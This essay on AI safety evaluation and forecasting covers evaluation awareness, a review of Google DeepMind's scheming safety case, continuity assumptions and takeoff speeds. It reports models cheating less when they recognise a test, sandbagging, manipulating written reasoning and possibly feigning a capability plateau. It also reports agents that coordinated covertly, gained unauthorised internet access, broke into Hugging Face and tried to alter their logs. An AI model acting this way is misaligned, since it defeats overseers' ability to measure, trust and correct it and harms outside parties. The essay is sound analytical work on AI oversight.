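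It can distort measurements of ability as well as behaviour. In a passage Ivanov quotes, METR describes planting fake labels in some of the tasks it gave to GPT-5. The model refused more tasks when a label suggested that the test concerned dangerous cyber capabilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. A developer who counted those refusals as failures would underestimate the model's ability. In the worked example, the true value might be 48 rather than the measured 40, so more than a third of the margin would be gone before the next model arrived.

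*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* makes a broader comparison, using 32,170 runs of six models from four companies. The models refused evaluation prompts 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than prompts written in the style of ordinary use. Features of the prompt predicted these refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested, so searching their reasoning for the word "test" is not enough. Evaluation prompts may also look more harmful, which would explain part of the difference without any awareness of being tested.

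*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that changed only how a task was labelled. peralice gave two successive Anthropic models a task in which cheating was easy and tempting. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent of attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 per cent.

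This result is tentative, coming from a few days' work on one artificial task, but it combines both of the gaps that developers have to bridge. The test's label barely affected the results for one model but strongly affected them for the next. Across a whole set of such traps, Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. But it still cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had a loophole, so its low score on the traps probably overstates its honesty.

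A developer can mistake a model's growing ability to recognise tests for safer behaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 34 per cent of cases when it suspects nothing and in 7 per cent when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer measures a cheating rate of 20.5 per cent. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises nine tests out of ten, the developer measures 9.7 per cent and concludes that cheating has fallen by about half, although both models cheat equally often in real use.

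There is evidence that models are getting better at recognising tests. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported on 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave, and 36 capability evaluations, which test what it can do. They had AI agents investigate these evaluations and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, according to METR. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a trap that invites misbehaviour. Telling two kinds of test apart is not quite the same as telling a test from real use, but a fake-looking environment helps a model do both. A model with this skill could behave well on alignment evaluations and do its best on capability evaluations without either score looking suspicious.

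Anthropic's own figures also show an increase. An automated judge examines signals inside the model and records whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without one, nobody can correct the audit's other results.

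Awareness of being evaluated doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the instructions, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the true objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false one changed the rate in the opposite direction.

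This may explain why a single sentence had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since "measures agent behaviour" comes close to naming the objective. Developers also can't correct for awareness by adjusting every model's score by the same amount, because the error depends on what each model guesses. A model that guesses better may score higher on the test without behaving any differently in use.

The most direct remedy is to measure behaviour in use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and production. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring during training and internal use alongside fixed tests. Observations from real use satisfy the condition behind the 3/n rule as long as the use stays the same. But they come only after the model has had the chance to do harm, so they are much more useful for frequent small failures than for a single catastrophic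 one.

### Google DeepMind's case that its models could not scheme

A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by showing that a model is unable to deceive its testers in the first place. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind attempted this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They presented a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated use. It concerned scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, by a model working inside the company. Their argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro has four steps:

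1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of stealth, so it lacks the first ability.
3. It did poorly on tests of situational awareness, so it lacks the second.
4. Lacking either ability would be enough, so the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The design is attractive because it does not depend on the model's intentions, and its conclusion still holds if one set of tests turns out to be wrong. Barrett and five colleagues spent about four months of combined work reviewing the case. They praised its clarity and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, but they judged its evidence by the standards of a deployment decision, and it was not clear to them that the company had used the case to make one.

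The reviewers' main objection is that the test results may not carry over to deployment. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment. They reached the same conclusion about situational awareness. Most of the awareness tests concerned configuration files and took place in a single session, whereas a deployed agent can learn about its situation from its instructions or from notes that earlier sessions left in memory. The stealth tests mainly examined the model without the tools and other programs an agent uses. The reviewers recommend testing the complete deployed system over several sessions, or narrowing the claim to what the tests covered.

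A model might also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, along with weak elicitation and evaluation awareness, but the reviewers found no evidence that ruled it out. The tests are meant to show that the model cannot deceive, but a low score shows this only if the model did not deceive the testers. This circularity is less of a problem for a weak model, since sandbagging convincingly takes some of the same skill that the tests measure. For a strong model, the reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision, and they also want evidence about the company's processes and oversight.

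The reviewers also dispute the first step, the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both incidents required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks, without any stealth. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss falls short of the billion dollars that the reviewers set as the minimum for severe harm. They propose either lowering the level of stealth that counts as dangerous or providing evidence that oversight of the AI system works in practice.

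If the dangerous level is lower, the margin above the test results is smaller and the safety case stays valid for less time. Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months. Bengio and colleagues' estimates imply that effective compute grows tenfold to thirtyfold a year, or two- to threefold in four months, which is less than Anthropic's old fourfold interval between evaluations. But a single fivefold elicitation gain would exceed that interval. Planning, creativity and an understanding of other minds make a model better at stealth, but they also make it more useful, and the reviewers point out that the company is actively trying to improve many such abilities.

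Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to specify an expiry date and the events that would end its validity. These events include a model update, a capability jump detected by continuous testing, wider deployment and new information about threats. After any of them, the developer would have to reassess the case before relying on it further.

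## Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

Google DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for successor models it had not yet built, which makes sense only if capabilities do not jump from one model to the next. The company had stated that premise in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where Rohin Shah and colleagues call it approximate continuity. They assume that general AI capabilities "will scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to these inputs. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities grow in calendar time.

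In a footnote, Shah and colleagues count a drastic rise in capabilities from a small increase in inputs as a jump, even if the curve is continuous. The assumption therefore limits the rate of change, like a Lipschitz bound, although they do not give a value for the constant L.

### What the assumption buys

If AI jumped straight from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, developers would very probably have missed some major problem. If capabilities grow gradually, a safety plan only has to handle the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale. Google DeepMind can then test its methods on each model, correct them, and leave more distant problems, including superintelligence and AI systems that edit their own weights, for later. According to *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah usually plans for a period of "somewhere between three months and five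 years".

The company can also use extrapolation to decide what to prepare. It can improve its detection of misuse before models get much better at cyberattacks, and strengthen the isolated environments that models run in before the models can copy their own weights out. Safety margins have to be wider when capabilities are less predictable. An emergency effort can deal with an occasional surprise, but Shah and colleagues think that protecting against arbitrary jumps would take too many resources.

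In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Shah, speaking only for himself, argued that companies don't need to test dangerous capabilities before every release if they set alarm thresholds well below the dangerous level. Tying the tests to a launch date also encourages a company to make them quick rather than thorough.

Shah makes an exception for propensities (what a model is inclined to do). Shah thinks these could differ sharply between one model and the next because they depend on the details of post-training, where a small change can have a large effect. The exception becomes more important as models improve. Once models are capable of causing severe harm, a developer can no longer rely on their inability and has to rely on the safeguards around them and on their propensities.

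As Mowshowitz argues in *On Google's Safety Plan*, steadily growing capabilities can also cause an abrupt change in behaviour, because new strategies start to work once a model passes some threshold. Suppose a model tries to evade its monitor only when it is more likely than not to succeed. If its chance of success rises from 40 to 48 to 56 per cent over three versions, only the third version tries.

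### Which jumps the plan tolerates

Shah and colleagues accept some sudden improvements, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

Google DeepMind considers a jump too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. It is less worried about smaller jumps because the harms that concern it most require complex plans, which an unreliable model would probably fail to carry out. By this standard, the jump from 40 to 65 in the worked example is tolerable, even though it crossed the developer's threshold of 60. But reliability matters less to an attacker who can try again. If a model that used to fail every time now succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, five independent attempts give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, though this only helps the attacker if nobody notices the failures.

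Surprises are too frequent if the company cannot deal with them at reasonable expense. If an emergency effort takes three months and surprises come at random, once a year on average, there is a 22 per cent chance of another surprise before the effort ends. If progress runs twice as fast, as METR estimated for October 2026, and surprises come twice as often, the chance rises to 39 per cent. Surprises can therefore be rare relative to research effort and still be too frequent for the people who have to respond, unless their work speeds up too.

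A jump is too general if it improves many abilities at once. A narrow jump is less dangerous because the model's other weaknesses still keep it from completing real tasks. Software security has partly fitted this pattern, since METR found a surge in disclosed vulnerabilities but a much smaller rise in exploited ones. But Pachocki (2026) points out in *An Alien Mind* that AI can become very dangerous by surpassing people in enough abilities, even if not in all. He sees a clear risk in security, where models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems.

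Mowshowitz objects that Google DeepMind does not make clear how large, frequent or general an improvement would have to be to break the assumption. He accepts that the company should plan mainly for gradual progress, but wants it to decide in advance who can raise the alarm if an experiment produces a huge jump in capability, and what happens next. This seems a modest request, since the company would have little time to settle those questions afterwards and strong commercial reasons to carry on.

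### The evidence for continuity

Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims. The first is that large jumps have historically been rare in heavily researched fields of technology. They explain that researchers divide up a problem, which limits the effect of any one breakthrough. If a hundred teams normally contribute one unit of progress each per year, and one team has a breakthrough worth ten, the total is 109 instead of 100. If the parts of the problem depend on each other, the unsolved ones hold back the rest.

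This reasoning is weaker for a discovery that improves many abilities at once. Shah and colleagues concede that a radically different training method could follow its own scaling law and start well above the existing one, though they think this unlikely. Reasoning models, which appeared seven months before the paper, were a mild example of such a change.

Google DeepMind also claims that general ability, averaged over many tasks, tends not to jump. Besides the work of Gadre and Ruan, it cites a 2024 study in which Owen predicted average scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. This is good evidence against enormous jumps, but it would not reassure the developer in the worked example, because an error of 20 points is the entire distance from 40 to 60, and a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings.

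Performance on individual tasks sometimes jumps, but it almost never goes from chance to above 90 per cent in one step up in scale. Most reported jumps are no larger than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few dramatic exceptions, including GPT-3 on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. In both cases, training compute had increased by roughly a factor of ten or more, which they say is rare for a new model compared with existing ones. Such an increase is less rare if algorithmic improvements count too, because Bengio and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows at least that much in a year.

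Finally, Google DeepMind's researchers consider specific stories of how AI might leap ahead and find them weak. The story they find most convincing is a threshold effect, in which some level of coherent reasoning unlocks many other abilities at once. They compare it with step-by-step prompting, which helps only above a certain scale. Suppose that after x doublings of compute a model scores 30 + 2x when it answers directly and 20 + 6x when it works step by step. Direct answers are better until x = 2.5, where both methods score 35. The best available score then rises by 6 points per doubling instead of 2, but it doesn't jump.

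The comparison works for a choice between two methods, but not for a task in which many steps must all succeed, such as the 20-step cyberattack, where small gains per step compound. For such tasks, Google DeepMind relies on the observation that other fields also have threshold effects, yet progress in them is rarely discontinuous.

### Hindsight and outside discoveries

Part of Shah and colleagues' evidence for continuity is that apparent jumps often disappear under a different metric, but they admit that researchers may find the smooth metric only after seeing the jump. Relying on deployment to discover abilities has a similar weakness, because users notice an ability when it becomes useful, after the jump has happened.

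Another doubt concerns elicitation. Many studies vary scale while keeping prompts and tools fixed, so they would miss a jump that comes from better prompts or tools. When a company invents such a technique, it can test the effects before release. But an outsider might publish a technique that greatly improves a model already in use and works through its ordinary interface. Every user would then have the new ability at once, before anyone had tested its safety. The company's inputs would not have changed, so the improvement would appear as a vertical line on its plots of capability against inputs.

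Despite these doubts, and the lack of any theory that rules out jumps, Google DeepMind judges the evidence for continuity "relatively robust". This judgment is reasonable for general ability under ordinary scaling. The evidence is much weaker for any single dangerous ability, and a developer's thresholds usually concern single abilities.

### Automated research as an input

The assumption is hardest to interpret when AI does AI research. Shah and colleagues think that AI systems able to do research at an expert level could well cause a large jump in capabilities over time. They would not count this as a violation of the assumption, because the systems' research is an input, and capabilities would jump only because research effort had jumped.

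They describe a standard growth model that shows how this could happen:

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder further progress becomes as software improves, and λ describes how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort grows in proportion to efficiency, so I = cA. Efficiency then reaches infinity at a finite date if λ/β is greater than 1. Estimates so far don't settle whether it is. The estimate for computer chess was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and the median for several other kinds of software was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount.

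For illustration, let λ = 1, β = 0.5 and both constants equal 1, with time in years:

| Months since the start | Efficiency of AI software | Research effort so far, in years at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 16 | 6 |
| 21 | 64 | 14 |
| 22.5 | 256 | 30 |

Efficiency in this simple model quadruples in twelve months, then in six, then in three, then in six weeks, and the formula reaches infinity after two years. Plotted against accumulated research effort R, the same growth follows the gradual curve A = (1 + R/2)², which stays finite for any finite R. Approximate continuity holds throughout, but a safety team that tests every three months would find a fourfold gain between months 18 and 21 and have no finite forecast for month 24. The model leaves out the possibility that experiments would need more computers than the company had, which would slow real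 progress.

Google DeepMind's answer is to automate safety work too, so that efforts on analysis and preparation grow along with efforts on capabilities. Shah told 80,000 Hours that alignment research is similar enough to capabilities research that the same AI systems could speed up both, provided that companies devote the computing power to alignment. He was less confident about governance, which requires different skills and is done by people who may not want to use AI. If governance falls behind, decisions based on test results could come too late even if the results arrive in time.

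Counting automated research as an input also makes the assumption hard to refute. If every leap in capability counts as evidence of a leap in research effort, no observation can contradict the assumption. Effective compute can be circular in the same way.

Shah's version in the interview avoids this problem because it is a prediction. He says a company can have a decent sense of how much capabilities will improve over some period, given the compute and labour it expects to use. The company could write down its planned compute, the number of AI agents doing research and the range of scores it expects. A score far above that range would count against the assumption, however much of the research was automated.

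Companies already measure some of these inputs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments per researcher since January 2025, and that it reached a record in mid-August 2026. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still required a person to intervene, so an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. A company would also have to fix the conversion rate between the two in advance, because otherwise it could adjust the rate afterwards until the curve looked smooth. *Continuity Assumptions* offers another reason to make precise predictions. Kulveit suspects that people's intuitions about continuity come more from how they do mathematics than from observation, and that single data points rarely change them.

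### OpenAI's series of systems

OpenAI came to a similar view but expressed it less precisely. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it used to see the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match skilled people across most mental work, as "a discontinuous moment". It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

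This change reversed OpenAI's view of releasing models. If AGI arrives suddenly, developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2. Developers learn how to make the next system safe by observing how people use the current one if AGI arrives gradually. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models and other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

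The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a critical reply by one of its researchers. The researcher notes that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, however steep that trend is. OpenAI itself expects a transformation greater than all the change since the 1500s, beginning within a few years. Being able to predict such an upheaval would not make it safe. The researcher accuses OpenAI of doublespeak for calling the transition both manageable and radical.

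That accusation goes too far, because progress can be smooth relative to compute and research effort and still be extremely fast in calendar time, as Google DeepMind explicitly allows. But the reply is right that smoothness alone doesn't ensure enough time to learn from each system.

MIRI's reply contains a stronger objection to OpenAI's hope that AI will help solve alignment. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to do this, how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe, or how far apart the two levels are. Suppose AI becomes useful enough for alignment research at 70 on some scale and capable of catastrophe at 73, and each new model gains 5 points. Progress is steady, but a developer can go from a model at 69 to one at 74 without having a model that is both useful and safe. A limit on the rate of change reliably prevents this only if the steps are no larger than the gap between the two levels.

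In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz names GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible examples of discontinuous progress. He worries more about future models for which existing precautions stop working. He supports gradual release, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was again describing progress as jumps, but his view is compatible with approximate continuity. He expects the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and to contribute more and more to their own development. He compares this with the three years since OpenAI's first promising results with reasoning models, so he seems to mean large changes over several years rather than leaps from one model to the next. He also attributes progress mainly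 to growing computing power and calls automated research a more dramatic form of the same scaling.

But Pachocki describes steady progress only over periods of several years. He says large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable the models are. A safety team that relies on the last model's test results needs progress to be smooth from one training run to the next.

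According to the essay, OpenAI can also rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning as a safety method, partly because the models have become better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without it. The decline was gradual, so the company noticed it while the method still had some value, as advocates of learning from each model would hope. But OpenAI does not yet have a proven replacement, and Pachocki thinks no company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

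### How the assumption has fared since April 2025

Google DeepMind assumed that progress would be both smooth and predictable, and the evidence is better for smoothness than for predictability. No publicly known model has gone from incapable to reliable across most abilities in one step. Epoch AI's index for reasoning models has risen roughly along a straight line, and METR found continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can check. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah still considered an unexpectedly large leap in capability within the next couple of years "pretty unlikely".

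Predictions have done worse. Pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February 2026, Cotra's forecast for the end of that year looked much too low by March, and Lifland and colleagues were surprised by how much AI research had accelerated. None of this strictly contradicts the assumption, which concerns progress relative to compute and research effort, because these trends and forecasts were in calendar time. Outsiders cannot plot progress against those inputs because the companies keep most of the figures private. Google DeepMind could do so for its own models, and could publish the scores it predicted from the planned inputs before each training run alongside the finished model's actual scores.

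## The debate over gradual and sudden takeoff

Google DeepMind assumes that AI progress is smooth relative to its inputs, but not necessarily over time. The older debate over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is mainly about time. If AI spends years at intermediate levels, developers and governments can learn from systems that are powerful but not yet overwhelming, but if it spends only days there, they have to get the strongest systems right without that experience.

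### Christiano's argument for gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". The argument has four steps:

1. Before anyone can build an incredibly capable AI system, somebody can build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse system is already almost as useful, both economically and militarily.
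3. People therefore pay to build it as soon as they can. If a system that could take over the world is worth a certain investment, a weaker one that could transform the economy was almost certainly worth half as much six months earlier.
4. The world therefore changes visibly before the strongest systems arrive.

Christiano also made a testable prediction, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the usual 3 per cent.

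If annual growth were 6, 12, 24 and 48 per cent in successive years and then reached 100 per cent, Christiano would be right, because output would have more than doubled (growing 2.2-fold) in the four years before it doubled in a single year. He would be wrong if growth stayed at 5 per cent for those four years and then jumped to 100 per cent, since output would have risen by only 22 per cent before the jump.

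Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history, and Christiano expected it to last only a few years. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so the two sides disagreed less than their labels suggest.

### Why a slightly worse system might be useless

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the second step. He argues that a precursor can contain nearly all the technology of a later system and have almost none of its effect. His example is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its initial size after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, which is 0.2 per cent more, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold.

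Christiano expects no such leap when AI begins to improve itself, because AI that is mediocre at research will come before AI that is great at it. If human researchers contribute 1 unit of progress a year, and AI's contribution grows from 0.5 to 1 to 2 units, total progress rises from 1.5 to 2 to 3, with no sudden jump when AI's contribution overtakes the researchers'.

The reactor is less of a problem for Christiano's view than it seems. Just above the threshold, the reaction needs 693 generations to double, which is fast only because a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second. In AI, a training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The dispute therefore depends partly on how long one round of improvement takes, and rounds that change only post-training or software tools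 could be much shorter than a full training run.

Yudkowsky also doubts that world output would reveal the change. Regulation and slow adoption hold back the economic effects of new technology, so growth could stay on trend until AI can act without anyone's permission. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if trials and approvals take most of the time. Christiano's test could therefore fail even if AI's abilities had grown smoothly.

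### The human precedent

Humans are the usual example of a sudden rise in ability. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes the argument that humans became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with earlier progress. AI might go through a similar change.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology. Traits that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness and will adopt anything that greatly increases it as early as they can. Yudkowsky answers that a few genetic changes to an ape produced an ability that extends from making stone axes to building nuclear plants, so a small change to an AI design might also bring many abilities at once.

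*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, raises another doubt. Humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways to share discoveries. In that case, the human precedent is weak evidence of how suddenly a single system could improve. One example can show that a jump is possible, but not how likely it is when thousands of well-funded researchers are looking for the same improvement.

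Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also object that people can always find a smooth curve afterwards. Yudkowsky grants that a nearly working reactor existed before the first working one, but only an hour before, and it would have warned nobody. Christiano replies that people should choose the curve beforehand. For Go, he would plot playing strength against research spending, and he suspects that the apparent leap by DeepMind's programs came largely from a leap in spending. He expects such surprises to become rarer as investment grows, because nobody can easily outspend an industry that has already invested trillions.

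AI is now much closer to that condition. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. But a well-funded field can still contain methods that have received little investment, as reinforcement learning for reasoning models showed in 2024.

### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to replace intuitions about progress with a historical record. It examined 38 trends in areas such as shipping, explosives and building heights. The researchers extrapolated each trend from its past and measured how many years ahead of the trend any sudden jump came. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, then went from 600 to 800 units in five years. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years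 of progress at the earlier rate, so it came 95 years early.

The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, caused by 63 events. Ten of these events produced a jump of more than a century that also clearly departed from the earlier trend. They include:

| Event | Change | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | A short message no longer had to go by ship, which took over a week | 2,085 |
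| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About four times the speed of the fastest liner | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight rose from 2 to about 4,500 times that of TNT | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | About 500 |

The first nonstop transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set a record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, the record jumped, reflecting years of improvement in speed. Similarly, an AI system could improve at most parts of a dangerous task for years, then suddenly become able to do the whole task when it learns the last part.

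The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The size also depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons, for example, were not clearly a jump in explosive power per unit of cost.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 32 per cent of the trends studied contained at least one large, clear jump, and that these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of total progress on average. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. The two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

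AI Impacts concluded in its analysis of AGI that a large jump was unlikely without some special reason to expect one, and it found the proposed reasons unconvincing. It based this low starting probability on about five verified cases of such jumps, far fewer than the full study later found. Grace wrote after that study that jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common.

A bigger weakness in applying the study to AI is that it measures jumps in years of progress. A century of progress may amount to little in a slow-moving field, but ten years of progress at AI's recent pace is enormous. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year on its index, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points, seven times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The jump that began with reasoning models was worth about nine months of progress, which is too small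 to count in this study. A low rate of ten-year jumps therefore offers little reassurance to a developer whose safety margin covers only a year of progress.

Grace's most useful finding for such a developer is that, of fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Reasoning models followed the same pattern, with a modest jump and then faster progress. Grace calls the finding a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a developer who sees a jump should prepare for faster progress instead of waiting for the old trend to return.

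### Growth that is continuous and explosive

A curve can also become arbitrarily steep without any jump. Let A be the ability of AI, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

dA/dt = A²

The solution is A = 1/(1 − t). Ability reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at t = 1 the formula has no finite value. The curve is smooth at every earlier moment, but its slope grows without limit, from 4 at t = 0.5 to 100 at t = 0.9 and 10,000 at t = 0.99, so no single Lipschitz bound holds all the way to t = 1.

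This curve looks harmless at first. At t = 0.1, A is 1.111, compared with 1.105 for ordinary exponential growth from the same start, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect reliably.

The equation is a special case of the research-feedback model that Google DeepMind describes, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. It assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress and that improvements never get harder to find, though in reality they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that is available only once.

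The balance between the benefit of extra effort (λ) and the growing difficulty (β) is the returns to research, r = λ/β. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, so growth is hyperbolic, with ever shorter doublings, if r is above 1, and the doublings get longer if r is below 1. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the times are:

| Returns r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
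|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 13.8 months | 43 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 19 days |

The first value is for computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* bases it on the open-source program Stockfish, whose developers record both the tests they run and the improvement from each change. Even this estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. The higher estimates for four other kinds of software are less reliable, because the researchers had only one figure for progress in each field and measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers.

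Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that existing estimates of r rest on weak data and misspecified models, and calls for experiments to settle the matter.

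Even a correct estimate above 1 would not guarantee an explosion, because researchers also need computers for their experiments. If every result takes one week of a researcher's time and one large experiment, a hundred times as many researchers with the same computers produce no more results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that when labour is such a poor substitute for computing power, an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one so much easier that progress would run away even with a constant number of human researchers. Historical progress gives little reason to expect this.

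Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this bottleneck is mixed. Large experiments may be unavoidable, but researchers can already learn a lot from small ones, and AI might improve the methods for extrapolating from them. If so, progress in automated research would itself depend on results changing smoothly with scale.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts growth as an explosion only if AI's own contribution keeps it accelerating, which excludes a temporary acceleration. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026 therefore does not show that r is above 1. AI may have taken over the easiest research tasks, giving a boost that soon levels off.

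### Continuity, time to react and warnings

People often conflate three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that progress is continuous, that it is slow enough for people to react to, and that warnings come before danger.

Continuous progress can still be too fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest. Points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but nobody would want to ski down it. On the path with r = 1.9, a safety margin of three doublings lasts 27 months at the start but less than three months from the eighth doubling onwards. A developer that needs six months to install new safeguards would have enough time at first but too little later, even though the margin in capability is the same.

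Progress can also be slow enough to follow and still be too fast for developers to respond in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* describes this as a gap between capability and control. Suppose a developer's safeguards can handle a danger score of 60 and improve by 1 point a month, while its models score 40 and rise by 3 points a month. Both rates are constant, but the models reach the safeguards' limit after ten months. The developer can still avoid the danger by delaying deployment until better safeguards are ready. Chan and colleagues give a physical example in which AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient.

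Intermediate systems serve as warnings only if somebody notices the signs, interprets them correctly and acts. Kulveit suggests monitoring a model during training with tasks that test for deception. But a commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* points out that a misaligned system might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level. Overseers would then see a plateau while its real ability kept rising smoothly.

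Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. The incident fits the gradualist expectation that AI will cause smaller failures before catastrophic ones, but it does not show that developers will correct the cause before a more capable system does the same.

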